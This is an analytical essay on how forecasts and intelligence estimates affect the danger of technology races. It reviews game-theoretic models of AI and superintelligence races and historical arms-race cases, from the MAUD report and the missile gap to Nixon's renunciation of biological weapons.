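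Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. Early on, nobody knows which line of research will work, and extra effort may gain nothing, as when physicists could not yet say how much uranium an atomic bomb would need. Near the end, the remaining steps are clear and a slightly faster team is likely to finish first. If so, a government could safely publish estimates of each side's strength in the early years of a race, but should become more careful about them as the technology gets close. Public forecasts, however, are likely to become more common as the technology gets close, because more people take an interest in it.

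Governments act on their beliefs about decisiveness, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can lead states to cut corners for an advantage that does not exist. Their example was the excitement over large language models, and they cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. AI's progress since then makes this a poor example, but the warning still applies to technologies whose prospects are exaggerated. An accurate forecast would help by showing how little a small lead is worth.

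An extension of the model also counts the loser's precautions, which would matter if both sides carried out dangerous tests before either finished. Each state then spends less on safety, because some of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows any capabilities, this can make safety fall by up to 45 per cent. A state that cares about avoiding disaster takes more risks against a reckless rival than against a careful one.

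### Leaders and frustrated followers

These models treat a race as a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead follows two states over time as they learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a basic version, or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. More knowledge makes any given version safer, which is a reason to wait, but the rival may deploy first. Each state can see how much the other knows.

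They find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and the follower has a reasonable chance of winning with a crude version of the technology, it gambles on deploying that version. If the follower catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so it has less reason to gamble. When enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to win with what it has, it waits, and catching up increases the danger.

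This seems to contradict the finding that close rivals are the most reckless, but the models differ in whether a follower can win from behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its advantage to stay safe and still wins, so a bigger gap means less danger. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a follower may succeed by deploying a crude weapon even though its rival knows more. Cyberweapons may fit this second model better, since a country can do serious damage with a program that is well behind the best.

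An intelligence estimate could therefore do the most harm when it leads a government to think it is somewhat behind a bitter enemy but still has a chance. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind might give up. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to decide which country to help or hinder. They think reducing enmity may work better, because it never raises the risk in their model.

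### Whether the technology is possible

A government has reason to join a technology race only if it thinks the technology is likely enough to be feasible. Suppose a programme would cost $10 billion, success would be worth $100 billion, and the government has an even chance of beating its rival. Joining is worthwhile only if the technology has more than a 20 per cent chance of being feasible, because 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 billion is $10 billion. A forecast that raises the estimated chance from 10 to 40 per cent would therefore bring the government into the race, and the opposite change would take it out. Better forecasting would calm a race over something impossible, such as the computers that Western governments feared Japan would build in the 1980s, but might start one over something that few people had thought possible.

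Most race models leave this decision out by assuming that both sides are already competing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to including it, because its two states choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically important thinking. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing carries none. The paper measures the harm from losing control of the technology, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. It also varies the winner's advantage, W, which is close to what the other models call enmity, and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ.

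If a state's rival has paused, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is its chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. A state should pause even though its rival is racing when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, P is one half, and the formulas give these ranges for C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
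|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

In the middle range, each state wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty makes a pause much easier to reach. Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing. This is plausible, but their model doesn't quite show it, because one of the two states always wins in their formulas, however large σ is, so superintelligence never turns out to be impossible. The variable σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and a large σ works like low decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The calculation with the $10 billion programme supports the conclusion about feasibility more directly.

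The same formulas show what happens when states learn that they are unequal. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, evenly matched states could agree to pause. If one state is 0.2 ahead in capability, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and it should pause whatever its rival does. The follower should race, because cutting corners gives it its best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". The danger comes from the follower, as it does in the work of Stafford and colleagues.

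### How dangerous the technology is

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, knowledge of danger is the safest kind to spread. If two evenly matched governments both come to believe that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, they pause in every case in the table. A forecast could persuade them of that danger without giving either any new capability.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The evidence shows growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still consider losing the race a greater danger.

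Good news about safety can encourage racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety improvements can partly or wholly cancel their own benefit by making states more willing to use the technology. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above that level the follower can hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Cutting the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall risk, though cutting it almost to zero would still be worthwhile.

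Evidence of danger can also reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that discovers a verifiable hazard. If the laboratory publishes its evidence, other people can protect themselves. But advanced projects make dangerous discoveries more often than less advanced ones, so a rival will suspect that the laboratory is ahead. The paper is partly a response to Anthropic's warning in April 2026 about a model that could find software vulnerabilities.

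Let q be the chance that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced. A warning causes the rival to speed up only if q is greater than

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is the rival's gain from speeding up against an advanced laboratory, and v_L is its gain against a less advanced one. The ordinary cost of speeding up is c, and h is the added cost once the warning has confirmed the danger. In Ding's example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. Since q is 0.7, the warning can provoke the rival even though it proves that the technology is dangerous. If a greater danger raised h to 5, u would be 0.8 and the warning would not provoke the rival.

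Advanced laboratories have more to lose from provoking a rival, so they stay silent more often. In the example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones. The rival takes this into account and speeds up after about 61 per cent of public warnings. If a regulator forced laboratories to publish all evidence of danger, the rival would have stronger evidence of progress and would always speed up.

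Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. It protects people somewhat less well than a public warning does, but some advanced laboratories use it instead. The chance that a public warning causes the rival to speed up falls from 61 to 8 per cent, and reporting reduces the probability of an accident more than six times as much as it did without the channel. But if laboratories are paid enough to publish, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the accident risk ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Without such payments, a laboratory whose only reason to speak is to prevent an accident will speak only if doing so lowers the risk.

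Ding's model is about companies, but a government faces much the same choice when its own scientists find a serious danger. It could share what others need to protect themselves while keeping the details of its progress secret. This is difficult when only an advanced project could have found the problem, because the warning itself then reveals that progress.

### What a rival intends

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how states that want only to be safe can make one another less secure. One state buys weapons for protection, and its neighbour fears an attack and buys more. Jervis argued that this security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Better forecasting is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a government can use it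 to prepare for a surprise attack or to plan one. Announcing a forecasting programme therefore does little to show that a government is peaceful.

Jervis had earlier contrasted two explanations for a rival's build-up, fear and aggression. Threats will make a frightened rival more afraid and concessions may calm it, whereas concessions will encourage an aggressive rival and only firmness will stop it. A forecast of the rival's strength doesn't show which explanation is right, because frightened and aggressive countries both build weapons. A government that gets better at counting missiles but not at judging motives may respond more quickly to a threat it has misunderstood.

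Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, treats the problem as one of trust in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing while its rival holds back at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It prefers to hold back, but only if its rival does too. If the probability that the rival holds back is t, restraint is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so the government should hold back only if t is above one half. A forecast that correctly raises t from 40 to 60 per cent can prevent a race without changing either country's strength or goals.

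Such forecasts are difficult because an aggressive country would also like its rivals to think it peaceful. Kydd argues that a government can build trust through actions that an aggressive one would be unwilling to take, such as a large one-sided cut in its forces. Promises are unconvincing because an aggressive government could easily make them too. Analysts would therefore learn more by watching for this kind of restraint than by scoring how friendly a rival's speeches are.

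A government also has to know whether its rival has kept a promise to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competitors, which could be firms or countries, advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Once the danger is large enough, each would rather stop if the other does. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow.

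This result can fail if news that a competitor has stopped reaches its rival slowly. A competitor that stops falls behind and remains in danger until its rival finds out and stops too. If that takes too long, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, endless racing is possible only if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Continued racing would bring disaster after an average of one unit. If both sides are sure that the other is rational, even very slow monitoring rules out endless racing.

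Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop makes monitoring far more important and its effects less predictable. A modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement that a large improvement would protect. Suppose, in the same example, that each side thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, both sides can still agree to stop on the same date, though they may also race. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each side prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first and the race always ends in disaster. If news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

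Sharing technology may sustain an agreement when monitoring is poor. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with the follower, and the follower stays out of the race in return. The idea comes from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. Cash payments would be less reliable, because the leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal. When the prize is large, such a deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small, so estimates of a rival's strength could help governments reach an agreement as well as lead them to race.

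### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real race. The percentages in these models can show whether a change raises or lowers the danger, but they don't estimate the danger of any actual technology. The results can also change with details that are hard to check, such as whether a follower can win with a crude weapon.

The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues assume that a state's information about capability is accurate. A government that overestimates its rival may cut corners in a race it was already winning, so a more accurate forecast would reduce the risk even in cases where the models treat knowledge as harmful. Comparing private with public knowledge misses this benefit because it compares states that know they lack information with states that have perfect information. Governments usually have partial information, with errors that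 may be large and often overstate the threat.

The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker that responds sensibly to what it learns. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government is made up of many people with their own interests, including politicians who must win the next election. Agencies that use alarming estimates to win funding, as DARPA did with Japan's computer project, may also ignore reassuring ones. The government would then hear mostly news about a rival's strength that leads to racing, even if its forecasters are right on average.

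Most of the models cover only who wins and whether the technology causes a disaster. They leave out how much sooner the technology arrives and the possibility that a country which expects to lose will attack its rival's laboratories. They also leave out the possible benefits of better forecasts outside the race, which might outweigh some added danger within it.

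## What scientific advice and intelligence did in past arms races

In the arms races of the twentieth century, accurate forecasts sped up weapons development about as readily as mistaken ones. In 1941 British scientists correctly told Washington that an atomic bomb was possible, and a year later American scientists wrongly feared that Germany was about to have one. Both beliefs sped up the American bomb project. Advice to slow down succeeded less often, and it worked best in 1969, when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he never expected to use.

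### About one pound of uranium

When the Second World War began, most physicists who had considered an atomic bomb thought it would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that about one pound could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They thought Germany might already be building such a bomb. They believed the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb, since no shelter could protect people from it. They wanted Britain to start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

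A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to explode, more than a hundred times the one pound that Frisch and Peierls estimated. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound, because they were right that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible. The mistake may even have made their case more persuasive. They warned that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, and a government at war might have been less interested in a project that needed so much more of a material nobody had yet separated.

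Britain set up a group of scientists, the MAUD committee, to check whether a uranium bomb was feasible. They began with "more skepticism than belief", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), and ended by recommending that the work get the highest priority. They estimated that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a separation plant would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Hiroshima bomb came about a year and a half after that date and was roughly eight times as powerful as the one they described. The American plant that used the committee's preferred separation method cost around $500 million, about 25 times the British estimate. The committee also dismissed plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

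The British scientists' main conclusion was right, and it reached people who could act on it. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, received a draft of their report in July 1941, days after a disappointing one from the US National Academy of Sciences. The British scientists were highly regarded in Washington and had supplied a plan for production. Bush's deputy, James Conant, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but he had changed his mind by September. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014) quotes him as saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first." Bush had a new academy committee check the British results, and in January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt returned its favourable report with his approval.

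The MAUD committee's work is a strong example of an accurate forecast bringing a technology sooner. American scientists already knew about fission but were mostly working on it as a source of power. The committee gave them a reason to work on a bomb instead, and the first one was ready only weeks before the Second World War ended. If the United States had decided to build it a few months later, it would have had no bomb to use in that war.

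### Two mistakes about Germany

The German army had funded uranium research since 1939. In the winter of 1941–42, after the Soviet army had pushed German forces back from Moscow, it first asked its scientists when they could deliver a weapon. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* reports that they said they could build a bomb in principle, but it would take enormous resources and would not be ready soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale and spent its money on rockets. The physicist Werner Heisenberg repeated the scientists' doubts to the armaments minister in June 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*.

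This forecast was almost certainly right about Germany. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the United States tested its first bomb, and the Americans had more industry and did not have their factories bombed. But the Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes how captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima on the radio and at first did not believe it. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. Some of the physicists later claimed they had not wanted to succeed. Walker treats this as a legend, though other historians believe they held back on purpose.

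American scientists made the opposite mistake. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, finds that their fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as the Germans were deciding against a large effort to build one. Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, wrote in a memo that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that German physicists had reached the same conclusions as his team and acted on them sooner. The memo also supported his request for a faster American programme.

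By the end of 1943, British intelligence knew much more about the German programme. It had a spy inside Germany, could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. The British told the Americans that the programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule it out until someone had explained away every report that pointed to one. The American work did not slow down. After an American team examined captured laboratories in November 1944 and found no bomb programme, only one scientist at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat, resigned.

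Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without reports of the German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American one. This is plausible for the wartime bomb, but a correct estimate of the German programme might not have prevented a later race, because the MAUD committee had already argued that no country would want to be without such a weapon even after the war.

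### What Flyorov noticed

Frisch and Peierls had asked for secrecy because even a rumour might give a German scientist the idea. American journals soon stopped publishing on fission. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the army, found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts.

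Flyorov was right, and he had worked it out from missing articles alone. But Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, and American officials think that discussions of the MAUD report in London probably first alerted the Soviets. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that these reports overturned a Soviet assumption that nobody could build a bomb in the foreseeable future. The same advice had failed when it came only from Soviet scientists, and Moscow took the idea seriously after learning that its allies did. Leading Moscow physicists had opposed Maslov's 1941 proposal for a military nuclear programme, according to the summary of his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*.

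Even then Stalin approved only a small programme, and its scientific director, Kurchatov, had to ask the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support. The full effort began after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked. The explosion influenced Stalin more than Flyorov's inference or the spies' reports had, although the spies' technical information later saved Soviet scientists time.

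### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, nearly three years earlier than American experts had predicted, according to the CIA's official history of the U-2 spy plane (1992). This underestimate led to demands for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, chaired the group, and Conant was a member.

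In something close to a modern probability forecast, the advisers estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight who attended still advised against such an effort. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, wanted the United States never to build the weapon, because it could destroy whole cities and had no limit to its power. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask the Soviet Union for a mutual promise not to build it, and pointed out that each side could detect the other's tests from a distance.

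President Harry Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. The military wanted the bomb, and several senators were pressing for it. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and once his advisers said yes, the decision took only a few minutes. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952 and a version that an aircraft could carry in early 1954, so the technical forecast was correct. It was also somewhat lucky, because calculations in 1950 showed that the design the advisers had in mind would not work, and success depended on a new one that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed in 1951.

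People still disagree about whether following the advice would have slowed the race. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, since it had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack and could have caught up soon after any Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. Soviet work on the weapon had begun before Truman decided, which supports his view. But York was probably right that waiting would have carried little risk, even if the Soviet Union had pressed ahead.

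### A frightening bomber and a useful panel

In 1953 an American attaché saw a new Soviet jet bomber, the Bison, at an airfield near Moscow. It flew over the city's May Day parade the next year, and American magazines asked whether Russia was winning the arms race. By 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade. Congress added more than $800 million to the air force's budget, largely for B-52 bombers that President Dwight Eisenhower had not requested.

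The predicted fleet never appeared. Even in October 1972, a declassified American estimate on The Black Vault website put the Soviet force at only 195 heavy bombers and tankers. Analysts had seen a few aircraft and a large factory and assumed that the Soviet Union would build what the United States would have built in its place. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) describes this kind of assumption as a persistent habit of the 1950s that American analysts began to overcome in the 1970s, when the Office of Net Assessment, among others, was studying how Soviet planners thought.

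The alarm over the Bison bomber also led to the tools that ended the alarm. On 27 March 1954 Eisenhower told his science advisers about the bomber and asked how to reduce the risk of a surprise attack. That July he authorised James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to recruit a panel. Its 42 scientists split into groups on attack, defence and intelligence, and held 307 meetings with the armed forces and intelligence agencies in twenty weeks.

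The small intelligence group, led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, took up a design for a jet-powered glider that could photograph the Soviet Union from above 70,000 feet. The air force had already rejected the design in favour of two other aircraft. According to the CIA history, the design's supporters all worked with the air force and could not get money for it. Land's group could bypass the air force. In November 1954 a CIA memo (CIA 1954) cited Killian and Land's group in its case for flights over the Soviet bloc, and Eisenhower approved the aircraft, which became the U-2, that month. It first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and photographed bomber bases with no Bisons on them.

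The panel also sped up missile development. Its February 1955 report asked Eisenhower to make the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) a national effort "of highest priority" (quoted in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *February 13, 1955*) and to develop a shorter-range missile alongside it. He agreed to both. The United States had its first few working ICBMs in 1959.

Some of the same scientists argued against a limit on testing. In March 1955 Eisenhower asked whether the United States should support a moratorium on tests of large nuclear weapons, since it was well ahead. The panel's deputy director, James Fisk, replied that the country still needed tests to adapt its weapons to different military uses, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at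 the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower wanted a few missiles as a threat, "but not 1000 or more", though the United States had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967.

Killian's panel therefore had opposite effects on the arms race. It made a dangerous missile arrive sooner, but it also gave the United States an aircraft it could use to find out that the Soviet Union was weaker than it had feared. Under Bostrom's principle of differential development, the aircraft should take priority over the missile, but the panel proposed both in response to the same fear of surprise attack.

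### The missile gap

The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a bomb to the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about producing missiles in large numbers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". American agencies disagreed widely about its size. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that a year earlier the CIA had expected 150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, the army and navy 50, and the air force 200.

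These differences reflected how little the agencies knew about Soviet missiles. According to a CIA (1961) annex on methods, bomber estimates rested on good evidence about production, while missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. Each agency could fill the gaps with assumptions that suited it, and the air force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimate of Soviet ICBMs.

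Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), completed that September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. It explained that the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few and wait for a better one. The explanation was correct, but even the low end of the estimate was probably too high. Historians generally count four launchers at the one operational base, plus one or two at the test range.

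| Forecast | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Approximate number later established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and navy, 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | fewer than 10 |
| CIA, 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | fewer than 10 |
| Air force, 1960 | mid-1961 | 200 | fewer than 10 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | fewer than 10 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 100 |
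| Air force dissent, September 1961 | mid-1963 | 250 | 100 |
| Defense secretary, February 1962 | mid-1967 | 350–650 | 570 |

Better evidence improved the forecasts as well as the counts. In 1960 the CIA expected 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, but the new forecast of 75 to 125 turned out to be right. The air force rejected the new estimate and still believed there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

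The correction did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, knew by late 1961 that the gap favoured the United States, but the administration still built a thousand Minuteman missiles. The air force wanted more, Congress was unlikely to accept far fewer, and Kennedy had promised to strengthen the country's defences. President Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967 that the satellites had shown American guesses to be badly wrong and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

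Publishing the correct estimate may have made things worse for a time. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of these, with 250 to 300 launchers by the American estimate, and they could reach American cities from Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to correct the imbalance and how much to protect Cuba from invasion.

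### Wohlstetter's count

By the late 1960s, many scientists and officials believed that the United States always overestimated the Soviet Union, built too much in response, and so forced the Soviet Union to build more. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, tested the claim of overestimation in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union later deployed.

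The predictions were mostly too low. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the real number in only two of 51 cases, and the top of the range reached it in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67 per cent of the real number. That figure overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the launchers they were counting already existed or were under construction. Among launchers not yet started, Wohlstetter found that the Soviet Union built three for every one predicted.

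He thought the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed officials towards the opposite error. Many Americans also believed that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed Soviet leaders agreed. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). When Johnson spoke of unnecessary building in 1967, the Soviet force was partway through doubling in a single year. It reached 1,527 launchers in October 1972.

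Wohlstetter also questioned whether an overestimate has to lead to a build-up. A government that expects an overwhelming threat may decide that no defence is worth buying, which was McNamara's main argument against a large missile-defence system. If it expects a small threat, an ambitious defence looks affordable. So the effect of an error depends on what the government thinks it can still achieve.

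A writer in The New York Review of Books replied that the opposite had happened, and that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. Wohlstetter's figures for missiles and bombers in the 1960s contradict this, since the real number was above the top of the estimated range in most of his cases. But he began counting just after the missile gap and left out new kinds of weapon. In the 1960s some American analysts mistook a Soviet air-defence system for a defence against missiles, and the Pentagon used the threat of such defences to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The Soviet Union later put several warheads on its own missiles.

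Paul Warnke, a former defence official, made a different objection in 1975. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by his grandson, also called Paul Warnke, he accepted the numbers but thought they hardly mattered, because neither side could gain from being ahead. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "apes on a treadmill" and proposed that the United States suspend some programmes to see whether the Soviet Union would follow.

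Wohlstetter's evidence refutes the claim that constant overestimates drove the whole arms race, but it doesn't rule out that overestimates drove it from 1955 to 1961, when the United States made its largest commitments to bombers and missiles. His evidence also didn't prevent later overestimates. In 1976 the CIA invited outside critics to review its estimates, and they predicted that by 1984 the Soviet Union would have about twice as many of one new bomber as it actually had.

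### Counting from orbit

Before satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check a limit on weapons. The Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, whom the Soviets regarded as spies. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from aircraft. Satellites let each side take photographs without the other's permission, and by the late 1960s each could count the other's missile silos.

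The American-Soviet agreements of May 1972 depended on satellite surveillance. One treaty limited each country to two small missile-defence sites, and a five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, at 1,054 American ICBMs and about 1,600 Soviet ones. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, rivals can stop racing if each learns quickly enough that the other has stopped. Satellites let each side learn this about missile silos, which take more than a year to build.

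Governments agreed to limit the weapons they could count. Satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement did not limit warheads, and the American total more than doubled during the 1970s. Military interests contributed as well, since the Pentagon wanted to keep its lead in warheads and, as Warnke notes, the Senate demanded a large modernisation programme in return for approving the agreements. Monitoring slowed the race to build launchers and missile defences, but some of the effort moved to weapons that satellites could not detect.

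### Giving up germ weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943. By 1969 it could produce anthrax and other agents in quantity, and tests over the Pacific had suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. That spring Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, assigned it to officials from several departments, and the president's scientific advisers wrote their own report. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued privately for giving up the weapons.

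The critics argued that germ weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and could infect the side that used them, and that nuclear weapons already deterred any attack. They did not claim that germ weapons would fail. Meselson added that the weapons were potentially cheap, so if the United States perfected them, poorer countries could copy the results and threaten American cities. He argued that American research was therefore reducing the country's own advantage. This was an information hazard argument, although nobody used that term at the time.

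Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the stockpile destroyed. He told his speechwriter William Safire that he would never use "the damn germs" and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The politics were also favourable, because the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism around the world and a nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. The military had little attachment to germ weapons and fought harder to keep its chemical ones.

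The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972. The treaty bans the weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

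According to another defector, Ken Alibek, Soviet officials had never believed that the Americans had stopped their germ-weapons work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that an American deception operation encouraged them by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of secret weapons work. Satellite images could not correct the mistake, because a germ-weapon factory looks much like a vaccine factory from above.

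The American review ended only the American side of the race. This still made the world safer than if both programmes had continued, because the United States stopped producing discoveries that others could copy or steal. The Soviet Union kept working without an American programme to match, which suggests that its fears and its scientists' interests could sustain the effort.

### Accuracy, subject or politics

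| | Sped up a weapon | Slowed a weapon | Little visible effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly accurate** | MAUD report; Killian panel on missiles | 1969 review of biological weapons | British doubts about a German bomb; 1949 hydrogen bomb forecast; September 1961 missile estimate |
| **Mostly mistaken** | Fear of a German lead; late date expected for the Soviet atomic bomb; bomber and missile gaps | German belief that nobody would have a bomb in time | Low estimates of Soviet forces, 1962–71 |

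Accuracy does little to explain the direction of these outcomes, since both rows of the table have entries in every column. The subject of the forecast explains more. Learning that a powerful weapon was feasible encouraged governments to build it, whether they learned this from British physicists, spies or an explosion. Judging that a weapon added little made it easier to give up. Estimates of a rival's strength had less predictable effects. High estimates led to more bombers and missiles in the 1950s, but the correct low estimate of 1961 did not lead to fewer.

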